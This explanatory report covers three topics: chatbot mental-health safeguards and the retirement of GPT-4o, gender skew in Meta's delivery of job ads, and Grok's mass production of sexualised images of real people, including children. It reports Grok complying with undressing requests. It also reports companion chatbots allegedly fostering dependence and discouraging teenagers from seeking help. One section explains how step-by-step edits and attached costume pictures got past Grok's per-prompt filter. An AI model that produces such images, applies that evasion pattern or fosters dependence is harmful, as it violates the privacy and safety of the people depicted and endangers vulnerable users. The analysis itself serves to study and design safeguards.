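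The right response to a flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Showing a helpline number to 999 people who don't need it does little harm, but alerting the police about them could do a lot. If a second check confirmed 90% of the true cases and cleared 95% of the false alarms, 617 people would remain flagged, about 92% of them true cases. However, the two checks together would miss 133 of the 700 people with signs, and the second would help much less if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

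### Safeguards, lawsuits and the retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI published the estimates alongside new safeguards. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and reports a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's standards. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, began sending sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

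In OpenAI's tests, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92% for prompts about psychosis and from 77% to 91% for prompts about suicide, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. The error rates do not represent ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around cases its models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. The tests also assess only what the model writes, so they cannot show whether people in distress fare better. Still, OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance, which it did not do when it released the April update.

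Families have sued chatbot companies. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) describes allegations that companion chatbots fostered dependence in teenagers and discouraged them from seeking help, with fatal results. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. A lawsuit can combine months of one person's chats with evidence from family and doctors, which log studies lack, but it can't show how common the harm is.

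In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers.

OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after protests, and retired it in February 2026. The withdrawal distressed users who had become attached to GPT-4o, and a study of Reddit posts found similar grief over discontinued AI companions.

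OpenAI had evidence that this could happen. In the survey by Phang and colleagues in November 2024, users appeared sensitive to changes in the model's voice or personality, and heavy users reported slightly more distress over them. But keeping GPT-4o would also have carried a risk, because the most attached users would have gone on confiding in a model that handled crises worse. In expert evaluations of high-risk conversations, GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025).

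A provider retiring a model could give long notice and remove it from randomly chosen groups of users a few weeks apart. It could then compare the well-being of consenting volunteers who had lost the model with that of volunteers who still had it. Everyone would eventually lose the model, so the comparison would deprive nobody of lasting access. The results would show how much support people need during the next retirement.

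### Separate baselines for age and gender

Williams and Scurrell argue that developers test AI systems as if every user were a typical adult. They propose tests and monitoring designed for six stages of life, from early childhood to old age. For teenagers, monitors would look at how long users take to end a session and how their contact with AI compares with their contact with people. They would also test how easily a persuasive system misleads older people.

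There is a good case for separate baselines by age. Two hours of conversation every night might be unremarkable for an adult who uses a chatbot at work, but a warning sign in a 13-year-old. A single cut-off would miss many children or flag many adults. But there is little evidence for exact cut-offs. Fang and colleagues report that older participants became more dependent on ChatGPT, but the estimate in their table is no larger than its standard error, and the trial included no children.

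A baseline taken from a group's current behaviour can also make a widespread harm look normal. If most teenagers used chatbots late into the night, a teenager who did so would be average for that age. Such baselines are useful for detecting sudden changes, but the threshold for action should be based on evidence about sleep, distress or lost contact with friends.

Providers should measure results separately by gender but not automatically set different thresholds for action. Separate results could show that a detector misses more men in crisis, or that an update has made advice to women worse. The trial found no gender difference, so it gives no reason to tolerate more dependence in one gender than in the other. Separate thresholds would also require the provider to know or guess each user's gender, and a wrong guess could change whether a person in crisis receives help.

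Making the flag rates equal could do harm too. If the hypothetical detector flagged 0.26% of women and 0.16% of men, a provider might require stronger signs of crisis before flagging women, until the rates matched. That would prevent some false alarms but also miss some women who really were in crisis. It would be better to find out which expressions the detector misclassifies and correct those errors for everyone who uses those expressions.

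## Job advertisements shown mostly to one sex

A woman who never sees a job advertisement doesn't know that she missed it, and the employer may have asked the platform to show it to everyone. Since neither has an obvious reason to complain, researchers have looked for this harm by buying ads themselves and checking who saw them.

### How an ad aimed at everyone can miss women

An advertiser on Facebook writes an ad and chooses a target audience, and Facebook then decides which people in that audience see it. Each time a space opens on someone's screen, Facebook holds an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that person. The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses to rank the ads:

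total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta's software bases this prediction partly on how people responded to earlier ads.

A small difference in these predictions can produce a large difference in who sees an ad. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click on an ad for mechanics, the quality score adds one cent, and the software predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women would click. The ad is then worth four cents when the viewer is a man and three cents when the viewer is a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 3.5 cents, the mechanic ad wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. If the ad were instead shown to equal numbers of men and women, women would make up 40% of the people who clicked. Rival ads vary in practice, so the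 real split would be less extreme. But the software would still learn mostly from men's clicks, and would get little evidence that women were interested too.

Prices also affect who sees an ad. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, a low bid will lose more auctions for women, even when men and women are predicted to be equally interested. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) tested this by running one ad on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% men at very low budgets and less than 45% men at high ones. An employer with a small budget may therefore reach fewer women without knowing it.

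### The lumberjack and cashier ads

Ali and colleagues then advertised eleven kinds of job, from lumberjack to nurse. They made five versions of each ad, four showing people of different races and genders and one showing nobody. They ran all the ads for the same 24 hours, with the same target audience and bidding strategy. The audience reached was more than 90% men for the lumber job ads and 85% women for the supermarket cashier ads.

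The ads ran at the same time and targeted the same people, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers, and the difference had to come from how Facebook's system treated their content. Facebook had previously said that the US housing department had "no evidence" that its delivery system created discrimination.

The skew also appeared too early for viewers' reactions to explain it. Ali and colleagues took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them almost completely transparent, so people saw a white square but the file still contained the picture. When the ads targeted all adult Facebook users in the United States, men made up 58% of the people shown the "masculine" squares and 44% of those shown the "feminine" ones. Since viewers could not tell the squares apart, software must have classified the pictures and steered the ads accordingly. An employer's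 new ad can therefore be skewed before anyone clicks on it.

### Separating bias from qualifications

The 2019 study could not rule out that Facebook's system was finding people with relevant experience, because lumberjacks and cashiers need different skills. Facebook could have replied that more men in the audience had experience of forestry, and US law lets advertisers favour people who meet the genuine requirements of a job.

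Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, dealt with this objection by comparing jobs that need similar skills at employers with different proportions of women:

| Job | Employer or trade with more women | Employer or trade with fewer women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Instacart, groceries (over 50% women) | Domino's, pizza (2%) |
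| Software engineer | Netflix (35% of technical staff) | Nvidia (19% of all staff) |
| Sales associate | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) | Leith Automotive (17.9% in car dealerships) |

The argument for the drivers goes as follows:

1. The researchers aim both ads at the same people. Anyone qualified to deliver groceries is also qualified to deliver pizza, so both ads have the same pool of qualified women and men.
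2. They run both ads at the same time, so the same people are online and the same rivals are bidding for them.
3. A system that considered only qualifications would then show both ads to the same share of women. The researchers don't need to know what that share is.
4. If the shares differ by more than chance would explain, qualifications cannot be the reason.

For example, if 40% of the qualified people online are women, the audience for each ad should be about 40% women. If the figure was 30% for the Domino's ad and 50% for the Instacart ad, the system must have used something besides who was qualified and online, such as a link between each employer and the sex of its current staff. This test works like the gender-swap test for care notes, except that the researchers change the employer instead of the person.

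The researchers ran each pair of ads on three separate audiences in February 2021. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant gap in the same direction as the difference between the workforces. In these runs, they had asked Facebook to find people likely to apply. When they instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the gaps shrank, but at least two of the three for each job remained significant. An employer's choice of goal may therefore add to the skew but does not fully explain it.

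On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was statistically significant. It barely passed the threshold, and the researchers say the difference ran opposite to what they expected. Nine tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false alarm more than a third of the time, so this result may well be due to chance.

However, the LinkedIn test was less sensitive. LinkedIn did not report viewers' gender, so the researchers used voter records to target men in half of North Carolina's counties and women in the other half, then inferred gender from the county. LinkedIn withheld some viewers' locations, which left 31% to 44% of views unclassified in one set of runs. In that set, women accounted for 49% of the classified views for the Domino's ad and 54% for the Instacart ad. With about 450 classified views per ad, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about nine points or more.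 A large skew on LinkedIn is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

The paired design also misses any skew that affects both ads equally. If a platform associated all driving jobs with men and showed both ads to audiences that were 80% men, the test would find no difference. A gap is therefore strong evidence of skew, but finding no gap is much weaker evidence that there is none. The method also depends on the two jobs being alike, which is easier to accept for two delivery jobs than for engineering jobs at a chip maker and a streaming service.

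### The US settlement

The US housing department filed a complaint in August 2018 that covered Facebook's delivery of housing ads as well as its targeting options, according to the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*. The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 and settled within days. Meta paid a $115,054 penalty, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, and agreed to change how it delivered housing ads, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms*. Meta voluntarily extended the new system to job and credit ads, but the settlement set no targets for them.

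Meta calls it the Variance Reduction System. It compares two audiences while an ad is running. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, and the actual audience is the people who have seen this ad. For gender, the variance between them is:

variance = ½ × (|eligible share of women - actual share of women| + |eligible share of men - actual share of men|)

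The shares are measured in impressions, the number of times an ad appears on a screen. If women received 55% of all impressions in the eligible audience but 40% of the impressions for one ad, the variance is 15%. To remove this variance, Meta would have to move 15% of that ad's impressions from men to women.

The system measures the variance repeatedly and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to reduce it. The model that makes these adjustments receives a numerical summary of each user but not the user's gender. The variance calculation leaves out impressions for people whose gender Meta doesn't know.

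For housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep variance by gender within 10% for 91.7% of ads, and within 5% for 84.5%. In July 2023, Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that an outside reviewer had confirmed compliance. The reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, recalculated the results from Meta's aggregated data and got the same figures as Meta. This confirmed Meta's arithmetic but not the accuracy of the data, because Guidehouse ran no test ads and had no access to Meta's internal data, as Imana and colleagues point out in the 2025 evaluation. Meta also proposed and paid the reviewer, although the Justice Department had to consent to the choice.

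The targets allow unequal access. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as having no variance by gender, because the system counts impressions instead of people. The targets also give an ad with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million. For race, the targets let up to 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. If housing ads follow the same pattern, Meta could meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not allege that Meta did it.

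*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) adds that the system does not protect against discrimination based on a combination of traits. Suppose an eligible audience contains equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. An ad shown only to white women and Black men, in equal numbers, would have no variance by gender or race, yet no Black woman would see it.

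### Did the system work, and who paid?

In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues ran 36 paired tests, each comparing the same ad with the system on and off. Leaving real housing ads undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they used ads for products such as golf, hair care and insurance, and switched the system on by declaring them as housing ads.

The system clearly reduced skew by race. Variance exceeded 10% in all 18 race tests without it and in none with it. But outsiders cannot see the eligible shares, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the results of ads run with the system on. This favours the system, because an average is bound to lie near the numbers that produced it. Of those 18 ads, 15 were within five points of the estimate, and this tight clustering is stronger evidence. The system had little gender skew to correct, as variance by gender was already below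 5% in 15 of 18 tests without it.

Meta's Variance Reduction System seemed to do less for ads declared as job ads than for ads declared as housing ads. With the system off, a hair-product ad reached an audience that was 60% to 65% Black. That share was 55% to 60% when the researchers declared it a job or credit ad, and about 43% to 44% when they declared it a housing ad. This suggests that the version Meta adopted voluntarily is weaker, but the researchers ran only one ad, three times under each label, and compared audiences by race. The test doesn't show how far the system corrects the gender gap in ads for actual jobs. Rerunning the Domino's and Instacart pair on Facebook would show whether that gap has shrunk since 2021, but not whether the system was the cause.

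Across all the tests, ads reached 9.8% fewer people with the system on, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw the ad less. Researchers call this levelling down, because it narrows a gap by taking opportunities from the better-served group without giving more to the other.

This loss was avoidable. Imana and colleagues also split a $20 budget equally among separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of tests, every group saw the ad more than under Meta's system. Employers can't do the same, because Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, bars job advertisers in the United States, Canada and Europe from choosing a gender. The rule stops employers from excluding women, but also from setting aside money to reach more of them. Meta could divide the budget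 for them.

Court oversight of the settlement was due to run until 27 June 2026, according to the US Department of Justice. Meta's May 2026 rules restrict which audiences advertisers may select but do not mention the Variance Reduction System. Outsiders can still check whether Meta is using the system by repeating the paired tests. If declaring an ad as housing no longer changes its audience, Meta has probably switched the system off or weakened it.

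### Two European rulings

The European cases began with tests by Global Witness, a campaign group. Turner's *Facebook Accused of Sexism With Targeted Job Ads* reports that in an early British test, 96% of the people who saw an ad for a mechanic were men and 95% of those who saw one for a nursery nurse were women. Global Witness later reported results for Britain, France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India and South Africa. Ekklesia reports that across the six countries, 90.9% of the people who saw the mechanic ads were men and 78.6% of those who saw the preschool teacher ads were women. In the Netherlands, 97% of the people who saw an ad for a receptionist were women.

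The pattern varied between countries. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that women made up 39% of the viewers of a psychologist ad in India but the majority in Europe, and 45% of the viewers of a pilot ad in South Africa. One would expect such differences from a system that learns from local behaviour.

Global Witness did not pair jobs with similar requirements, so differences in qualifications might explain its results. This objection matters less under European equality law, which prohibits indirect discrimination, meaning a practice that looks neutral but puts one sex at a disadvantage without an objective justification. Once complainants have shown a pattern that suggests discrimination, the defendant generally has to justify it.

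In 2023 Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights to investigate Meta. On 18 February 2025 the Institute found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender in how it showed job ads to Dutch Facebook users, according to the complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira. Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Institute concluded the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it. The Institute's opinions are not legally binding.

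France's Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, also ruled against Meta in 2025 after a parallel complaint. It too can recommend changes but not impose them.

When Global Witness presented its findings in 2023, Meta replied that it did not allow advertisers to target job ads by gender, according to a copy of the group's report in the AI Incident Database. This does not answer the complaint, which was about what Facebook does after the advertiser has chosen an audience. Facebook gave a more relevant response to the earlier British complaint, saying that its system tries to show people the ads "they will be most interested in", Global Witness reports. But a prediction about the average woman is a poor reason to withhold a job ad from the women who would have clicked on it.

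The Dutch finding that Meta should have monitored its algorithm is reasonable, because Meta had ample warning. The 2018 US complaint covered ad delivery, and Ali and colleagues published figures for job ads in 2019. By 2023 Meta was also measuring the gender balance of US housing ads while they ran, so it had the technical means to do the same for Dutch job ads.

### What outsiders can learn without Meta's data

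Researchers can buy job ads and show that a platform skewed their delivery by sex without the advertiser requesting it. If they compare ads for jobs that require similar qualifications, they can also rule out qualifications as the cause. But each audit covers only a few ads, so researchers cannot tell how common the skew is among all job ads. They also cannot count the women who would have applied for a job if they had seen the ad. Meta could show how common the skew is by publishing how many women and men each type of job ad reaches. Counting the missed applicants would also require employers' application records.

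These audits depend on the reports that platforms give advertisers. Researchers can sample the images a chatbot posts in public, but there is no public record of who saw an ad. Global Witness also ran tests in Indonesia, where Facebook's reports did not identify viewers' gender. Even Facebook's fuller reports classify people only as male, female or uncategorised, so researchers cannot use them to tell how ads reach non-binary people.

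MediaPost's *Meta Further Consolidates Ad-Targeting Options* reports that Meta was removing some manual targeting options from January 2026 and pushing advertisers towards automated targeting. That need not prevent a gender audit, since Ali and colleagues found similar skews when they targeted all US users. If Meta's software chose the whole audience, Meta would be even more clearly responsible for the result. Losing Meta's reports of viewers' gender would do more damage, because researchers would need to upload lists of people and infer gender from location, as they did on LinkedIn. If Meta also blocked those uploads, researchers would have to recruit volunteers to record the ads they see, or create fake accounts, which takes a lot of work and breaks most platforms' rules.

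Since June 2025, Meta's ordinary data queries no longer show how many people in each group an ad reached if the query's start date is more than 13 months earlier, according to Meta's *2025 Out-of-cycle changes* (2025). Developers can still request these figures through a slower process. Auditors should save them promptly, because impressions count views, and 100 impressions among women could come from one woman who saw the same ad 100 times.

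Repeated audits would be fairly cheap. The 2021 project cost nearly $5,000 in ads and took months to design, but running its three pairs of ads on three audiences, at $50 an ad, costs $900 per platform. A regulator could do that every three months for $3,600 a year per platform, plus staff time. It should use new audiences each time, because the platform may have learned from the previous round which people tend to respond.

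## Grok and the mass production of sexualised images

At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok posts many of its images publicly on X, which xAI owns, so outsiders could count the results posted there within days. Job ads on Facebook are harder to monitor from outside, because only Meta has a full record of who sees them.

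### From launch to restriction

Grok has an account on X, and any user can tag it in a reply to get an answer in the same thread. In late December 2025, Musk announced that users could also have Grok edit images posted on X with one click. Use rose sharply on 29 December, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). Two days later, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

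Apps for undressing women in photographs had existed since about 2019, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. But *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that making and spreading such an image used to take four steps: finding a tool, obtaining a photograph, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere. On X, the tool, the photographs and the audience were in one place, and Grok's reply was a public post, often directly under the woman's own picture.

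X restricted the feature twice. On 8 or 9 January 2026 (accounts differ), it began allowing only paying users to request images from Grok's account, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. It also said that Grok would stop users generating images of real people in bikinis wherever such images are illegal.

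### How many sexualised images?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which researches online hate and disinformation, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The New York Times put the number at 1.8 million or more. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, had already analysed a sample from the first days but gave no total.

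| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered | 29 December to 8 January | 31 December to 8 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| Images analysed | 20,000, chosen at random | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000 |
| What counted | Photorealistic people in sexual poses or in revealing clothing, including swimwear | Sexual images of women | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis |
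| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million of 4.6 million | 1.8 million of 4.4 million | None |

The difference in period explains little of the gap between the two totals, because CCDH's two extra days added about 200,000 images, of which perhaps 130,000 were sexualised. The Times counted only women, which explains more of the gap. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images of people in minimal attire showed women. If the same was true of the sexualised images in CCDH's sample, CCDH's estimate for women alone over the Times's nine days would be about 2.3 million. The remaining gap of about half a million must come from the definition of "sexual" or from mistakes by the software that applied it. The Times called its own estimate conservative. Running both classifiers on the same few thousand images would show how much each cause contributes.

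CCDH reports an F1 score of 95% for its classifier. This score combines precision, the share of flagged images that are sexualised, with recall, the share of sexualised images that the classifier flags. It doesn't show whether the estimated total is too high or too low. If precision and recall were both 95%, the wrongly flagged images and the missed ones would cancel out in the total. A precision of 91% and a recall of 99.4% would give the same F1 score, but the true total would be about 2.75 million. Sampling error is much smaller, at about 30,000 images either way.

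None of these totals is a count of non-consensual images. CCDH did not collect the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not tell whether the people shown had agreed or whether the originals were already sexualised. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, for example, would probably count as sexualised under CCDH's definition.

Bouchaud found stronger evidence about consent in a separate sample of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Nearly all were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. Many of these people were asking questions, and the author of a post isn't always the person in its photograph, but the figure still suggests that few users were editing pictures of themselves. Some women objected publicly, including one who wrote on 5 January, "Immediately delete this."

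Most requesters were probably men. About 83% of those whose profile picture showed a face appeared male, though fewer than a third of profiles showed a face. Women were most of the targets partly because users chose to edit many more pictures of women than of men. Bouchaud's figures imply that about 60% of the images of women showed minimal attire, as did about 40% of the images of men. A monitor who compared only those rates would see a ratio of 1.5 to 1 and miss that more than four times as many minimal-attire images showed women as showed men.

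### From 101 images to 23,000

CCDH found 101 sexualised images of apparent children in its sample of 20,000. Since Grok made about 4.62 million images in the period, each image in the sample represents about 231:

101 × (4,620,000 / 20,000) ≈ 23,300

A different random sample would have contained slightly more or fewer such images. When something is rare, the standard deviation of the count is roughly the square root of the count, which here is about 10. The 95% range extends about two standard deviations either side of 101, from 81 to 121 images. Multiplying by 231 gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images.

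That range accounts only for random sampling error. An AI-assisted process selected possible images of children for human review, so the reviewers never saw any it missed. If it found only two in every three, the true total would be about 35,000, well above the top of the range. The reviewers also counted only people who were clearly under 18, which excludes teenagers who look older, though they could have mistaken some young-looking adults for children. The range also doesn't account for images that disappeared before CCDH collected its data, or indicate how many of the images were of real children. It is also unknown whether the people shown consented. This matters only for the adult total, because a child's agreement would not make a sexual image acceptable.

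Bouchaud found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal attire among 20,000, less than a third of CCDH's rate. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Bouchaud's sample came mostly from before the surge, and the definition used excluded sexual poses in ordinary clothes.

The estimate has also changed in retelling. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is the middle of a range, not the minimum. CCDH's category also includes children in swimwear, so some of the images might not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

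### Did the block work?

Conger and colleagues found that in the week after the 14 January announcement, Grok's account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still generated images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The block did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also reports that the app still undressed real people in images.

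Later tests found further failures. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites Reuters findings that Grok still produced sexualised images when users told it the subjects had not consented. In June, researchers showed that users could still make fake nudes with Grok, according to Hutchinson's *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (2026). The same month, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on Grok's platform. Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) reports that in September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok had enabled users to generate child sexual abuse material.

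Tests of this kind show that a safeguard can fail, but not how often it does. A tester who gets one forbidden image in ten attempts and one who gets one in a thousand can both report that the system still makes such images. Old images found on a platform may reflect slow removal rather than a failure to block new ones.

Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, measured how often Grok's public account still produced such images. They first asked X for data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request public data to study risks to society, but X refused. They then set up ten accounts to visit Grok's page of replies at random times each day and save the latest conversations. They acknowledge that this probably broke X's rules. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected 2,039,067 conversations, including 51,477 in which Grok generated an image.

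The images were still available for 50,041 of these conversations. An AI model that can read text and images flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. Excluding the 57 in which users presented themselves as the person in the picture lowers the rate to 2.94%. A user's wording is only a clue to consent, since users can lie about who is in a photograph.

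The team used a single reviewer to limit how many people had to look at disturbing images. The result therefore depends on one person's judgement, and in a smaller test three of the researchers had sometimes disagreed about which images were intimate or showed real people. The missing images add uncertainty, because X or the users may have deleted them for being abusive. But even if every missing image had been a case, the rate would have been below 6%.

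This 3% is not directly comparable with the 53% or 65% found around the new year, because Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled, a much narrower category than people in revealing clothing. They also warn that they have no earlier data of their own, so they cannot tell whether the abuse rose or fell. Still, the difference is probably too large for the definitions alone to explain, and the Times had seen Grok refuse bikini requests. The block most likely reduced the abuse on Grok's public account considerably without ending it. Confirmed cases continued throughout the study, at about 41 a day in the sample alone.

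### Why small edits get past the checks

Users asked Grok to make clothing more revealing in 60% of the confirmed conversations, to change it for a sexualised outfit in 54%, and to remove clothes or expose more of the body in 42%. Other requests were for a different pose, a more transparent fabric or a larger body part. Only 5% of the conversations included a specific request for swimwear, the one example of revealing clothing that X had named when it announced the block.

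A safeguard that checks each prompt alone will miss much of this. Requests to undo two buttons, shorten a hem or change a fabric are ordinary in fashion photography, but each edit starts from the previous result, so small changes add up. Suppose a system scores how revealing an image is from 0 to 10 and blocks any edit that adds more than 2 points. A user could start with a photograph that scores 1 and make four edits that add 2 points each, reaching 9 without being blocked. If the system compared each result with the original photograph, it would block the second edit, because its score of 5 is 4 points above the original.

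The text of a request may also be harmless even when the pictures are not, which leaves a text-only filter with almost nothing to detect. In 28% of the confirmed conversations, users asked for a particular costume, typically by attaching a picture of it and telling Grok to put it on the person.

Fontana and colleagues inferred this weakness from the requests that succeeded, without testing X's filters directly. They recommend checking the whole conversation before publication, including the original photograph, any attached images and the result. A user could try to evade this check by saving a half-edited picture and starting a new thread, so X would also need to recognise images that Grok had already altered.

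Some of the abuse is easier to stop by suspending accounts. The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, nine of whom accounted for a fifth of the cases. If X had suspended each user after the first confirmed case, it could have prevented up to 687 cases, or 45%. The sample missed many of Grok's conversations, so some users with only one case in it probably had others. However, a suspended user can open another account.

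About 81% of the targets appeared to be women, and 86% of the conversations involved only one target. The AI model classed 23% of the targets as private individuals, but it identified people's public roles correctly only about half the time. The researchers believe the true share of private individuals is higher.

### How X and xAI responded

X at first held users responsible. A spokesperson told reporters that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", according to TechSpot. In mid-January X added that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and promised to remove such posts. X and xAI did not answer the Times's request for comment.

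Punishing users makes sense for the few accounts that make many of the requests. But the punishment comes after the image is public, and on X, Grok's own account publishes the image.

In September 2026, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports that Musk denied being aware that Grok had ever produced "any naked underage images". CCDH's estimate does not show whether Grok produced such images, because it covers sexualised images and not only nudity. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports a warning from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child abuse images. The charity had found that people used Grok's app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

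Other legal claims concern how xAI built the system. Vergnolle cites a complaint alleging that the company failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails", and accusations that it trained Grok on child sexual abuse material.

### Investigations in Britain, the EU and elsewhere

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. X replied in time, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. In February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction and announced a test of Grok on X using accounts that Ofcom controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert.

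The Online Safety Act covers services where users interact with each other, search services and services that produce pornography, so it does not cover many private conversations with chatbots. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the standalone Grok service for producing illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. X's January block did not apply to that service either. Britain's data protection regulator opened a separate investigation.

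On 14 October Ofcom began what The News International calls a new phase of the case, in which the regulator will decide whether X met its duties. A decision may still be some way off. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator is still gathering evidence. If it finds reasonable grounds to believe X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let X respond. The case now covers only illegal content, after X fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

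The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on platforms that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). Articles 34 and 35 of the Act require X to do both (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).

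That case was still open on 3 December, when Vergnolle pointed out that X's annual risk reports had never mentioned Grok. The Commission must issue preliminary findings and hear X's defence before it can impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. It opened its case against Meta over scam advertisements in April 2024 and did not reach preliminary findings until 3 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people began to apply in the same week.

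Conger and colleagues report that authorities in the United States, India and Malaysia had also begun investigations by late January, and TechSpot adds France, Australia and Brazil. Vergnolle links to a March report in Le Monde that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value.

### Duties to remove the images

A person in one of these pictures usually needs it taken down long before any regulator reaches a decision. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, a duty enforced by the Federal Trade Commission. But the Act covers only nudity and sexually explicit images, so it would not apply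 to many of the bikini pictures in CCDH's count.

In Britain, platforms must take down illegal intimate images swiftly once they know about them, and must take proportionate steps to stop users encountering them. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put measures in place against the spread of such images and deepfakes.

Removal duties depend on platforms acting on reports. In a 2024 audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported images on X as non-consensual nudity, and X removed none of them within three weeks. When the researchers reported images for breach of copyright, X removed them quickly. Repeating that audit now would test whether X meets the 48-hour limit.

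Even if a platform met every removal deadline, a woman would still have to discover an image of herself before she could report it, and a user could ask Grok for a slightly different one while she waited. Removal limits how long an image circulates, but preventing Grok from posting it requires a check before publication.

### Signals in the first days

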